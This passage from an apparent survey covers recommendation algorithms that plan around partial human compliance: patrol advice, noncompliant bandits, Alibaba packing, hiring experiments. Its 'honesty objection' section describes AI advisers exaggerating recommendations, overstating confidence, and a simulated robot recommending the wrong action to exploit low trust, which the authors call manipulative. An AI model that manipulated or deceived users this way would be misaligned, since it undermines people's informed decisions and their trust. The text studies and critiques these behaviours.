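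The officers could also leave a schedule if they thought another location would be more productive. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with TRUSTS. Officers may be more willing to follow a plan that sends them where they expect to catch people. A model with a fixed compliance rate leaves out this effect.

### When the compliance model is wrong

Average compliance can hide the rate that matters. Suppose teams follow 90% of advice to set out on the deep patrol but only 60% of advice to carry on. The average score is 2.3. If the two rates are reversed, the score is 6.8, although average compliance is 75% in both cases. The decision to advise the deep patrol depends only on how many teams carry on. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method still works if compliance differs between states, provided the developer has an estimate for each state.

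Compliance can also depend on what the software recommends. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants set prices with an algorithm designed to keep prices high. When a competitor undercut them, the algorithm recommended a low price until both sellers had charged it, and then a return to the high price. Many participants adopted the algorithm but often rejected particular prices, especially when following them looked costly. This prolonged the periods of low prices, and market prices were lower than in the experiment's baseline condition. Like the rangers who turn back midway, the sellers made the early sacrifices a plan required without getting its later benefits.

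Advice may change later compliance too. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) models an app that tells workers when to drink water or seek shade, and assumes that their probability of complying equals their current trust in the app. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who can tire of receiving recommendations, and assumes that following them can make patients either more tired or more confident. In the patrol example, advising the deep patrol at 80% compliance yields 5.8 points, 0.8 more than the safe patrol. If that first patrol exhausts the rangers and compliance drops to 70%, advising the deep patrol after that yields 4.3 points each time, 0.7 less than the safe patrol.

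Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect planning for such changes in trust to be intractable in long decision problems, and suggest estimating θ during use, which the next section covers. But teams would do the safe patrol anyway, so recommending it provides no evidence about θ, and the software may keep recommending it long after compliance has risen above 75%.

If the developer knows only a range for θ, the advice that is best at the lowest value in the range has the best worst case. With compliance between 60% and 90%, the software would recommend the safe patrol, which guarantees 5 points. If compliance is actually 90%, that is 2.7 points per patrol less than the best advice for that rate would earn.

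The baseline can be harder to estimate than θ, because habits matter most in situations that operators seldom reach without the software. No team went deep into the park before the software sent it there, so old records don't show what teams do midway through a deep patrol. If half the teams that ignore the advice to carry on would finish the patrol anyway, the deep patrol becomes the better advice at 50% compliance instead of 75%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to plan for the worst of several plausible baselines, but someone still has to decide which baselines are plausible.

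The model also assumes that operators decide whether to follow each recommendation independently of whether they followed the last. Suppose instead that half the teams always follow the software and half never do. Then no team turns back midway, because the teams that would have turned back never set out. Advising the deep patrol yields 7.5 points on average in this case, compared with 2.5 when every team follows half of the advice. A developer who knows only that compliance is 50% cannot tell the two cases apart, so the log has to record the team.

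Finally, the model treats deviations as unrelated to anything the operator knows. McLaughlin and Spiess avoid this assumption by using potential actions, as in the earlier instrumental-variable analysis. The result of the advice is then the outcome of the recommended action when people comply and the outcome of their own choice when they don't.

Suppose 30% of teams on the deep patrol turn back because they see the river rising. They lose 10 points, but would have lost 30 by carrying on. The other 70% finish and score 10. Teams that set out then score 4 on average, as the compliance model predicts for 70% compliance midway. The model also predicts that the average will rise to 10 if a manager forbids turning back. It would actually fall to −2, because the teams that see the river rising would carry on when they should turn back. The result that higher compliance never hurts therefore does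 not justify making advice compulsory when operators have private information.

### The honesty objection

At 70% compliance, the software recommends the safe patrol, although a completed deep patrol would be worth twice as much. This misleads a team that takes the recommendation to mean "this is the best thing you can do." The team also loses 5 points if it would have completed the deep patrol. If rangers find out that the software rates another patrol higher than the one it recommends, they may trust it less and follow its advice even less often.

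Philosophers have long argued about cases with this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you can do is go and be pleasant, but if you go, you will get drunk and ruin the day. Actualists hold that you should decline, because what you ought to do depends on what you would actually do later. Possibilists hold that it depends on what you could do, so you should accept and be pleasant. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* describes the general pattern, in which doing the thing well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst. The deep patrol case has the same ranking, with scores of 10, 5 and −10, but the team is likely, not certain, to turn back.

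The two sides disagree less about what to advise than about what the person ought to do. In the blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses Professor Procrastinate, who would accept an invitation to review a book and then fail to write the review. Doug Portmore, a possibilist, grants that we ought to advise the professor to decline, but denies that the professor ought to decline, since he can control whether he writes the review. Chappell replies that the professor cannot yet control this when he has to answer the invitation. On either view, an adviser can recommend declining. But Chappell also notes that an adviser may have reason to give insincere advice when it would lead to better results.

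Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model gives fairly honest recommendations. In every state, it recommends the action that is best given how the operator will probably behave afterwards, so the operator would never do better by ignoring the recommendation. The software could truthfully show rangers the message, "Since three in ten teams turn back, take the safe patrol."

Other models of how people respond lead to advice that is harder to defend. Ma and colleagues allow any form of response to a recommendation. In their example, a system recommends an acceleration to a driver. If the driver always accelerates harder than advised, the best recommendation is lower than the target acceleration.

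*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser who exaggerates to offset other influences on the user. Suppose the adviser wants a final forecast of 100, and the user starts at 80 and averages that with the recommendation. The adviser should recommend 120. If the user also consults a personal AI assistant that suggests 90, and weighs all three numbers equally, the best recommendation is 130. In an experiment with 69 participants, a simple version of this policy reduced the average error of final forecasts but did not eliminate it. The same formula applies whether the adviser's target is the truth or whatever the adviser's institution prefers.

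In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scans buildings and advises a human partner whether to put on protective gear. In one version, a partner who does not follow the advice does the opposite. If the partner follows only 10% of recommendations, the robot can get the partner to take the right action 90% of the time by recommending the wrong one. The robot then has an incentive to keep trust low, and Guo and colleagues call its behaviour manipulative. They corrected it by adding a reward for gaining trust, which is largest early in the mission, and report that this reduced team performance only slightly.

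Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether misleading people about an AI's confidence improves their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people's final predictions improved in four tasks when an AI appeared more confident than it was. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that both overconfidence and underconfidence made joint results worse, because people relied on the AI when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right. The results may differ because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the exaggeration to data from thousands of interactions in which people received AI advice. An exaggeration that helps one group of operators could worsen another group's decisions, or the same group's once they have learned to expect it.

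A developer could forbid such recommendations. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) calls a recommendation manipulative if the system has information showing that the user's own experience favours a different action. It points out that a system restricted to other recommendations may be unable to reach the best overall result.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) suggests that the risk of losing trust can make a system more honest, but may not be enough to keep it honest without a rule. In its model, a seller recommends products to a series of buyers. When lies are more likely to go on record, the seller lies less, but generally still lies some of the time. The seller also settles for a lower level of trust, because trust is harder to maintain.

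One way to tell acceptable adjustments from manipulation is to ask whether the advice would still work if operators knew how the software had chosen it. The advice to take the safe patrol would still work, because rangers can check the reason for it against their own experience. But a user who knew that the adviser had added 20 to get a forecast of 120 would subtract the 20 again.

The software could also give operators the facts behind its choice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that highlighting true information may work reasonably well even when the designer and the decision-maker have somewhat different aims and do not fully trust each other, although it leaves this case to future work. In the park, the software could show each team the value of both patrols and the share of teams that turn back. A team that knows it will finish could then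 choose the deep patrol, which software that relies only on the average would not have recommended.

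## Algorithms that learn how people respond to advice

A recommender that plans around partial compliance needs estimates of how often operators follow advice and how good the results of each action are. It can learn both while in use, but its recommendations then have to get good results now and also produce data for later. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to try several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to find out which pays best, and loses money on the bad ones in the process.

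Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. If patrols succeed 50% of the time in one sector and 40% in another, 30 visits to the worse sector add 3 to the regret. An algorithm that always sends a tenth of its patrols to the worse sector has linear regret, which here grows by one lost success every 100 patrols. A good algorithm makes such mistakes less and less often. If its regret after *T* rounds grows like √*T*, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the regret and halves the average loss per round. In simple problems, the best algorithms' regret grows like log *T*, which is slower still.

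### Crediting the advice or the action

Suppose the software recommends sector A, and the team goes to B and finds snares. A bandit algorithm has to count that success for one option or the other. Della Penna and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Chosen* credits the recommendation, whatever the operator did.
- *Actual* credits the action.
- *Comply* credits the action if it matched the recommendation, and discards the case otherwise.

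Under Chosen, the software faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the options are pieces of advice, so the usual guarantees hold. But it can learn slowly. In the earlier river example, going to the river raised compliers' success by 20 percentage points, while advising it raised overall success by only 10. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Actual learns faster if the people who deviate would have fared the same as everyone else.

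If they would have fared differently, Actual can lose the guarantee. In the earlier example of rich and poor patients, a harmful treatment looks good because healthy, rich patients always take it. A bandit algorithm that uses Actual or Comply will keep recommending the treatment to everyone. With equal numbers of rich and poor patients, this lowers wellbeing by an average of 0.125 per patient, or 1,250 over 10,000 patients, and more data will not correct it. Actual also fails if people do the opposite of what the software advises, because it learns which treatment is better and recommends it, so nobody takes it.

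### Trying all three rules

Della Penna and colleagues' HierarchicalBandit runs three learners, one for each rule, and learns which of them to trust:

1. A top-level algorithm picks one of the learners.
2. That learner picks a recommendation.
3. The operator acts, and the software records the recommendation, the action and the outcome.
4. The top-level algorithm credits the outcome to the learner it picked.
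5. The Actual and Comply learners update by their own rules, even if another learner made the recommendation. The Chosen learner updates only if it made the recommendation itself.

If Actual is misleading, its advice gets poor results and the top-level algorithm picks it less often. The three learners change as they gather data, so the top level uses EXP3, a bandit algorithm that does not assume fixed success rates. With *k* treatments, regret compared with the best single recommendation grows no faster than √(*Tk* log *k*).

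The second hybrid, ThompsonBounded, is built on Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each recommendation, draws one rate at random from each range, and makes the recommendation with the highest draw. The ranges narrow as evidence accumulates. ThompsonBounded runs Thompson sampling under Chosen and does the draw twice. If both draws select the same treatment, it continues with Thompson sampling. If they differ, it takes its recommendation from HierarchicalBandit. With two treatments, the draws differ 18% of the time when the sampler selects one treatment 90% of the time, and 2% of the time when it selects one 99% of the time. Compliance data therefore affect the advice mainly at the start, and regret still grows only like log *T*.

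Della Penna and colleagues tested both hybrids on records from the International Stroke Trial, which assigned stroke patients at random to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. For each simulated trial, they drew 10,000 patients from these records and counted how many more were alive after 14 days than if treatments had been chosen at random. The gain was 9.2 patients with HierarchicalBandit, 8.9 with ThompsonBounded and 7.9 with ordinary Thompson sampling, the best of the algorithms that ignored compliance.

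The hybrids' advantage is about one life per 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence intervals are 8.1 to 9.7 for ThompsonBounded and 7.2 to 8.7 for Thompson sampling. They overlap enough that the difference could be due to chance, even with 2,000 simulated trials of each. The version of HierarchicalBandit that scored 9.2 used a simpler learning rule than the one in the proof.

The researchers did not know what some patients took, so they assumed that anyone who deviated received the opposite treatment. A patient who missed four doses of aspirin might therefore count as having had none. Actual alone beat both hybrids in this simulation. The hybrids gained less but offer protection in cases like the rich and poor patients, where Actual and Comply did much worse in a separate simulation.

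### Regret for advice and regret for compliers

Kallus calls the problem an instrument-armed bandit because each recommendation is an instrument that influences the treatment without determining it. The definition of regret depends on the algorithm's goal. Regret for advice compares the algorithm's results with those of the best recommendation. Regret for compliers counts only people who take whatever the algorithm recommends, and compares their results with those of the treatment that is best for them.

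These can conflict, as in Kallus's earlier example, where five-eighths of patients are compliers and the rest respond to each recommendation in their own way:

| Treatment always recommended | Average result | Regret for advice, per patient | Regret for compliers, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.125 | 2.125 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

An ordinary bandit algorithm settles on recommending treatment 3, because that advice gives the best results. Its regret for advice grows more and more slowly, but its regret for compliers keeps growing by about 0.625 per patient, because compliers would do better on treatment 1. If an algorithm settles on recommending treatment 1, its regret for advice keeps growing instead. Kallus proves that whenever the best advice differs from the best treatment for compliers, at least one of the two regrets must grow linearly. The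 conflict disappears when there are only two treatments and no defiers, because advice then changes only the compliers' treatment.

Other benchmarks work less well. Giving everyone treatment 2, the best single treatment, would average −0.625. Against that benchmark, an algorithm that recommends treatment 3 has negative regret even though compliers never get their best treatment. Giving each group its own best treatment would average 0.625, but no algorithm can do that because the software cannot tell the groups apart.

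Kallus's own algorithms look for the best treatment. They record how often each recommendation leads to each treatment and how well each recommendation turns out, and then solve for the value of the treatments. In the river example, 60% of teams go to the river if told to and 10% go otherwise, so if *R* is the success rate at the river and *E* the rate elsewhere,

0.41 = 0.6*R* + 0.4*E*

0.31 = 0.1*R* + 0.9*E*

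The solution is *R* = 49% and *E* = 29%. After each round, the software updates these estimates and usually recommends whatever looks best. It occasionally makes a random recommendation instead, but less often over time.

This calculation assumes that the river helps every kind of team by the same 20 points on average, including teams that never go there. If that holds, and the recommendations shift actions enough for the equations to have a solution, regret for compliers grows like log *T*. But the developer has to set the amount of random advice using quantities not known beforehand, such as the gap between the best treatment and the others. Kallus gives a version that estimates these quantities as it runs, but that version has no guarantee. The tests are numerical examples, each run once.

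Kallus argues that clinical trials should minimise regret for compliers, because everyone might comply once a trial has shown that a treatment works. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, replies that neither minimising regret for compliers nor minimising regret for advice is right in general, and that developers should choose between them according to what they will deploy. Suppose each of two treatments is right for half of patients, and the clinician can tell which patients need which but the software cannot. Every patient gets the right treatment if the software can recommend that clinicians use their own judgement, but only half do if it has to choose one treatment for everyone. A hospital that will leave the decision to clinicians should therefore minimise regret for advice.

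Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, uses the same records of recommendations, actions and outcomes, and updates in phases that double in length. It solves for the treatments' values only once the data show that recommendations change actions enough to make the answer stable. Until then, it reports a wide range for each treatment and doesn't name a best one, though it can still identify the best recommendation. Della Penna proves that the ranges are valid and that BRACE eventually finds the best recommendation and, if Kallus's assumption of equal effects holds, the best treatment. The method in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Noncompliance* (2025) estimates only one treatment's average effect, and adjusts the probability of each recommendation during the experiment to make the estimate more precise.

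### When the software cannot see the action

An app that recommends a pill may record whether the patient recovered but not whether the patient took the pill. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) adapts Thompson sampling to both observable and unobservable deviations from the software's recommendations.

If the software can see which actions operators take, it counts how often each recommendation leads to each action and how often each action succeeds. It then draws plausible rates from both sets of counts and makes the recommendation with the highest resulting chance of success. If the actions are hidden, the software has to infer them from the outcomes, and different explanations can fit equally well. Suppose one recommendation succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. Everyone may be complying, with actions that succeed 60% and 40% of the time. But the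 results would be the same if 75% of operators complied, the rest took the other action, and the actions succeeded 70% and 30% of the time. The first recommendation is better either way, so the software can still give good advice without knowing how well the actions work.

Stirn and Jebara simulated both cases, with two possible actions and two kinds of situation. The table shows the regret for advice:

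| Version of Thompson sampling | People follow 60–70% of advice: median (mean) | People follow 30–40% of advice: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores deviations | 21.2 (24.6) | 18.8 (19.5) |
| Uses only cases where people complied | 4.4 (4.6) | 233.7 (233.6) |
| Sees every action | 5.1 (5.6) | 5.1 (5.7) |
| Infers hidden actions | 6.2 (32.4) | 8.6 (28.4) |
| Infers hidden actions after 40 random recommendations per situation | 6.5 (14.2) | 7.3 (18.9) |

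Inferring hidden actions usually works well, but a few early surprises can make the software overconfident in the wrong recommendation, and these failures raise the average regret. Starting with random recommendations makes such failures less severe. Stirn and Jebara do not prove a regret bound for their new versions, even when the software has data on every action.

These simulations rule out confounding, because an action has the same success rate for everyone who takes it. In the example of the rich and poor patients, the version that sees every action would recommend the harmful treatment forever because, like Actual, it pools the outcomes of everyone who took that treatment. Stirn and Jebara also used the stroke trial's records, and the version that sees every action appeared to do best. But they simulated patients from trial-wide averages, which again removes confounding. Between 88%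 and 98% of patients complied, depending on the drugs, so there was little to gain from modelling deviations.

### Learning the compliance rate during a series of decisions

In the bandit problems so far, one decision does not affect the next. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) deals with a series of connected decisions, like the deep patrol in the previous section. Its algorithm does not require the compliance rate θ or a model of how actions lead from one state to the next, but it does require a description of what operators do when they ignore the advice.

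After each decision, the algorithm updates θ to the share of recommendations that operators have followed so far. It also updates *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the long-run value of action *a* in state *s*, by moving it part of the way towards

reward + discount factor × [θ × the largest *Q* in the next state + (1 − θ) × *Q* of the baseline action there]

Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for such problems, leaves out the baseline and treats θ as 1. In the patrol example, it would value setting out on the deep patrol at 10 points, the score for finishing. If the new algorithm estimates θ at 70%, it moves that value towards 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, less than the 5 points for the safe patrol.

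Faros and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones if compliance is constant, the baseline is known and deterministic, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate as data accumulate. The proof does not cover their simulations of a shop and a machine in need of repair, because the steps in those simulations did not shrink. With θ at 70%, the algorithm still earned more than ordinary Q-learning or the baseline. When θ was below 50%, it did only slightly better than the baseline.

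The estimate of θ can be too high, because operators appear to comply whenever the recommendation matches their habit. If half of the recommendations match their habit and operators follow 60% of the rest, they will seem to follow 80% overall. In the park, the software would then recommend the deep patrol, which is the better advice only when θ is above 75%. A developer can avoid this error by counting only cases where the recommendation differs from the habit.

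### Learning responses from private records

A single compliance rate doesn't describe what people do instead of following the advice. The November 2026 method of Ma and colleagues allows for any pattern of responses and learns from old records without experimenting on anyone. Its inputs are the known cost of each action in one fixed situation and a log of past actions, grouped by recommendation. The log stays on a trusted server:

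1. The software picks a recommendation that looks good or whose results are still uncertain.
2. The server draws a batch of past responses to it and adds random noise to each before sending them.
3. The software rounds each noisy response to the nearest possible action and corrects the average cost for the errors that the noise causes.
4. It updates its estimates for that recommendation and similar ones, then picks again.

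The correction works because the amount of noise the server adds is known. Suppose there are two actions, and the noise makes each look like the other 20% of the time. If 30% of drivers braked, 38% will appear to have braked, and the software can calculate the true share as (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.3.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers with five possible accelerations. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² has the lowest penalty, but drivers who reject that advice usually brake. At 45% compliance, it is better to advise drivers to hold their speed, which gives an average penalty of 0.92, compared with 1.02 for advising 0.5 m/s². If compliance is known to be at least 90%, the software can recommend 0.5 m/s² without using any records.

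The method guarantees that the gap between its final recommendation and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of batches. It also guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the software receives. Apart from a small probability of failure, changing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε. When Ma and colleagues compared their method with one that ignores deviations, they used a noise level that gave an ε of 15.6 at 45% compliance. This protection is very weak, since it allows a factor of about six million. With the most noise they tried, ε was 0.45 and the factor about 1.6, but the recommendations were worse. These figures also assume 3.2 million records per recommendation, far more than a park or hospital is likely to have.

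### Compliance that depends on earlier advice

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, from May 2026, models a health app whose users become more or less willing to follow advice as a result of earlier advice:

tomorrow's engagement = persistence × today's engagement + effect of being asked + effect of following + random change

Patients are more likely to follow a recommendation when their engagement is higher. Suppose a patient at engagement 0 follows half of all recommendations, persistence is 0.5, receiving a recommendation lowers engagement by 1, and following it raises engagement by 0.5. Ignoring random changes, the patient's chance of following tomorrow's recommendation is 50% if the app recommends nothing today, 38% if it makes a recommendation and the patient follows it, and 27% if it makes one and the patient doesn't follow it.

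The paper's algorithm, UCB-BOLD, takes a daily record of engagement, recommendation and response. It estimates the effects in the equation, adds a bonus for recommendations whose effects are uncertain, and computes a long-term plan. When enough new data have accumulated, it updates the estimates and plans again. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*.

The researchers compared UCB-BOLD with simpler methods on 100 simulated patients over 730 days. For 30–40% of patients, always giving the same advice or ignoring its later effects typically worked about as well as the best possible plan. UCB-BOLD's gains were among the other patients. In the half of patients for whom each algorithm did worst, UCB-BOLD's regret averaged about 13% of the regret from random advice, compared with 37% for the next-best method.

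The simulated patients came from the same model that UCB-BOLD assumes, which favours the algorithm. The researchers fitted that model to a trial in which 16 office workers received hourly prompts to stand or move, and treated each hour as a day. The trial did not measure engagement, which UCB-BOLD needs to observe every day. The simulation also added a motivating message that was not in the trial and was assumed not to tire patients.

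### What has to stay the same

None of these papers tested its algorithm on people who were receiving its advice. The stroke trial and the office trial supplied real data, but the advice and the responses to it were simulated.

| Algorithm | What its guarantee or model assumes about people | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| ThompsonBounded (Della Penna and colleagues) | The mix of responses is constant | Simulated patients drawn from trial records |
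| Treatment-finding bandits (Kallus) | The mix of responses is constant, and treatments differ equally for everyone | Invented examples |
| Thompson sampling with seen or hidden actions (Stirn and Jebara) | Each recommendation leads to each action at a constant rate | Invented examples and averages from trial records |
| Q-learning (Faros and colleagues) | θ is constant and habits are known | A simulated shop and machine |
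| Learning from private records (Ma and colleagues) | Responses were constant while the log was collected, and remain so afterwards | Simulated drivers |
| UCB-BOLD (*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*) | Willingness changes, but by a constant rule | Simulated patients fitted to a small trial |

HierarchicalBandit can tolerate some change because EXP3 does not require constant success rates. Its guarantee covers responses that drift for reasons unrelated to the advice, but the guarantee is only that it will do nearly as well as the best single recommendation, which may be poor if the right advice changes over time.

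If an algorithm wrongly assumes that compliance is constant, the error can take a long time to show. Suppose rangers followed 90% of their first 1,000 recommendations, then lost trust and now follow 60%. The running average that Faros and colleagues use would still be 85% after 200 more recommendations. It would take another 800 to fall to 75%, and until then the software would keep recommending the deep patrol. Giving recent decisions more weight would make the estimate adjust faster, but it would also make it noisier when compliance had not changed.

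Operators may also change their behavior as they learn about the software. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who learns from experience when to rely on an AI's stated confidence. If the person has 5 levels of confidence and the AI has 20, there are 100 combinations to learn about, and in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to √(100*T*). The person can learn faster if the event being predicted is always at least as likely when either the person or the AI is more confident that it will happen. This analysis assumes that the AI stays the same while the person learns, whereas most of the algorithms above assume that people stay the same while the software learns. Neither assumption holds when operators and software learn from each other at the same time.

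## Making advice feasible and useful to the person who receives it

The algorithms in the previous section estimate how often people deviate and plan around it. Developers can also find out why people deviate and change the advice, as the PAWS developers did after rangers tried to walk patrol routes planned by an early version. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) reports that one route in Uganda crossed a body of water, so the patrollers walked along the edge. On the first patrol in Malaysia, in November 2014, the planned route went north over ground so steep that the team headed northwest, where the slope was gentler. The software had planned both routes without any terrain data.

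### A street map for forest patrols

Fang and colleagues rebuilt the planner around what they call a street map of the forest:

1. The software divides each square kilometre into pieces 50 metres across and marks those that are easy to walk, such as ridges, streams and old patrol tracks.
2. It picks access points, mostly where easy ground crosses the edge of a square.
3. Within each square, it links the access points by the paths that take the least effort.
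4. It joins these links into patrols that start and end at base camp and take no more effort than 10 km on flat ground.

On gentle slopes, each kilometre of climbing counts as roughly eight extra kilometres of walking, so a 5 km walk with a 500-metre climb uses about 9 km of the day's limit. Leaving a ridge or stream adds a penalty, and slopes steeper than 30° are not allowed.

Ridges are easier for rangers to walk, but tigers and poachers use them too, so the easier routes should also be better places to look for snares. The researchers confirmed this by joining patrols. Because access points lay on the edges of squares, some routes took rangers over a mountaintop, a short way down the far side and back up. Rangers would skip the descent, so the team made mountaintops access points. They also added a limit on working time, because a loop takes longer than walking out and back along the same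 ridge, where rangers record each sign only once.

Rangers told the researchers that the new routes were easier to follow, and the GPS track of one patrol in August 2015 stays mostly on the recommended route. Fang and colleagues do not report a compliance rate. Rangers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre over 130 km of PAWS patrols, compared with 0.57 over 625 km of earlier patrols in the same area. The earlier patrols were for a tiger survey, and Fang and colleagues say the comparison is not fair. It also cannot show what the street map contributed, which would require comparing the new routes with the old ones.

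Keeping to ridges could also leave gaps in the records, because rangers would miss snares on the slopes. A variant of the software lets planners set how often it picks routes through unpatrolled land. On 20 km of such land, rangers found 1.09 signs of human activity per kilometre, although that is only about 22 signs in total.

### Box sizes at Alibaba

Workers in Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from software on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The instructions are meant to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from them on about 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box.

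Some deviations came from workers' private information. The software didn't account for whether items could be folded or squashed, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. Other deviations came from complexity. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes. Such an order may fit the recommended box only if packed in a particular way, and a worker who can't find that arrangement, or doesn't want to keep looking, will use a bigger box.

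The researchers trained a model on past orders to predict when workers would switch to a larger box. When a switch was likely, the new software recommended a larger box from the start. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the cutoff was a predicted chance above 50%. The team tested the software for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages handled by 757 workers, assigning orders at random to the old or the new software.

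Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise the result as reductions of 19.3% in non-compliance in Alibaba's warehouses and 4.5% in packing time, but both figures apply only to the targeted packages. The abstract of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of targeted packages under the old software and 23.8% under the new, a fall of 5.7 percentage points, or 19.3% of the original rate. (A summary on Van Mieghem's university website gives 30.1% and 24.5%.) Even if every deviation in the warehouses had involved a targeted package, the overall rate would have fallen only from 5.8% to about 4.7%.

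The 29.5% is also low for orders predicted to have a better-than-even chance of rejection. It suggests that the prediction model overestimated the risk, and that workers would have packed most of the targeted orders without switching to a larger box. The software prevented about six switches for every 100 orders whose advice it changed. Larger boxes cost more, but Miller reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material, and that the new software could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

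If a worker would have used the large box anyway, recommending it raises compliance without changing the package. The company gains only if the worker no longer spends time on the small box first, so packing time is better evidence than compliance that the new recommendation helped.

The new advice also affects later retraining. Once the software recommends large boxes for awkward orders, Alibaba can no longer tell from the log which of those orders workers would have managed to pack in small boxes. It could keep learning this by giving the old advice for a random share of orders, as it did in the experiment.

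### Advice for the decisions it can change

Alibaba changed its advice where it expected workers to reject it. McLaughlin and Spiess start instead from the decisions that a recommendation could improve. They consider a manager deciding whether to hire an applicant, with software that can recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or give no recommendation. Like the ranger teams in the earlier example, the manager may ignore the advice, comply with it or defy it. Because the software can also give no recommendation, there is a fourth possible response, in which the manager makes one decision without a recommendation and the opposite decision after either recommendation.

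McLaughlin and Spiess assume that managers neither defy advice nor respond in this fourth way, so a recommendation matters only when the manager follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose software recommends hiring 100 applicants, 62 of whom are good. The manager would have hired 70 of the 100 anyway, rejects 10 despite the advice, and hires the other 20 because of it. If only 5 of those 20 are good, the advice does harm, even though most of the applicants it recommends are good.

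They tested this idea in an online experiment with 1,083 participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants and could earn a $2 bonus for a correct one. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted. Engineering applicants were always good, as were 60% of Sales applicants and 40% of Communications applicants. The software used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. McLaughlin and Spiess assigned participants at random to one of four algorithms or to no advice:

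| Algorithm | How it chose its advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | Most likely to be right for all applicants of that type | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Most likely to be right for Sales and Communications applicants of that type | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | As Predictive, but no advice for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
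| Complementary triage | As Complementary, but no advice for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The Predictive and Complementary algorithms gave different advice only about type E applicants. Of the five type E applicants, two were good engineers, one was a good Communications applicant and two were bad. Predictive recommended hiring all five, which was right for three of them, while Complementary recommended rejecting all five, which was right for only two. However, participants knew that engineers were always good and tended to hire them whatever the software recommended. Someone who did that and otherwise followed the advice would get three of the five right with Predictive and four with Complementary. Complementary led to the best decisions even though its advice was right for only 72% of all applicants.

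The participants had unusually good information. They could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and a description of how their algorithm worked, and a comprehension test had excluded about a third of the people who started the survey. Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received advice misunderstood something about their algorithm, and in that group the differences between algorithms were mostly too noisy to be significant. The designers also knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas a hospital or a police force would not know this about the people it advises.

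McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule they call learning from mistakes for developers who have only records of unassisted decisions and their outcomes. The software recommends an action if people who chose the opposite on their own were wrong often enough, which means at least half the time when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Otherwise it gives no advice. The rule cannot make decisions worse if people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if the software does not worsen the decisions they make on their own.

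Because the rule is cautious, it can miss the best recommendation. Of the type E applicants whom participants rejected without advice, 53% were good, so the rule would recommend hiring type E, whereas the best algorithm recommended rejecting them. A developer cannot tell from records of unassisted decisions that people would override the advice for engineers and follow it for the others. The rule would switch to rejecting type E only if the developer assumed that people were roughly four times as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

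### Withholding advice

The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether software should sometimes give no advice. When it withheld advice for types B and C, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the Predictive algorithm and 1.5 points lower than with the Complementary algorithm, though the second difference could be due to chance. Leaving a decision to people helps only if they decide well on their own. In theory, Complementary triage was the best of the four, since a person who used all the information perfectly would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions with it, but real participants made about five.

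Withholding some advice may also make people rely more on the advice they do receive, as Noti and Chen found in a 2023 study cited by McLaughlin and Spiess.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also account for the operator's time. They study settings such as radiology, where an expert makes a judgement before seeing the software's. Advice can improve the decision only if it contradicts the expert, but contradictions take time to resolve. Their method estimates how often each expert is wrong and how likely that expert is to accept contradictory advice, given the confidence of both the expert and the software. It withholds advice when the expected benefit doesn't justify the time.

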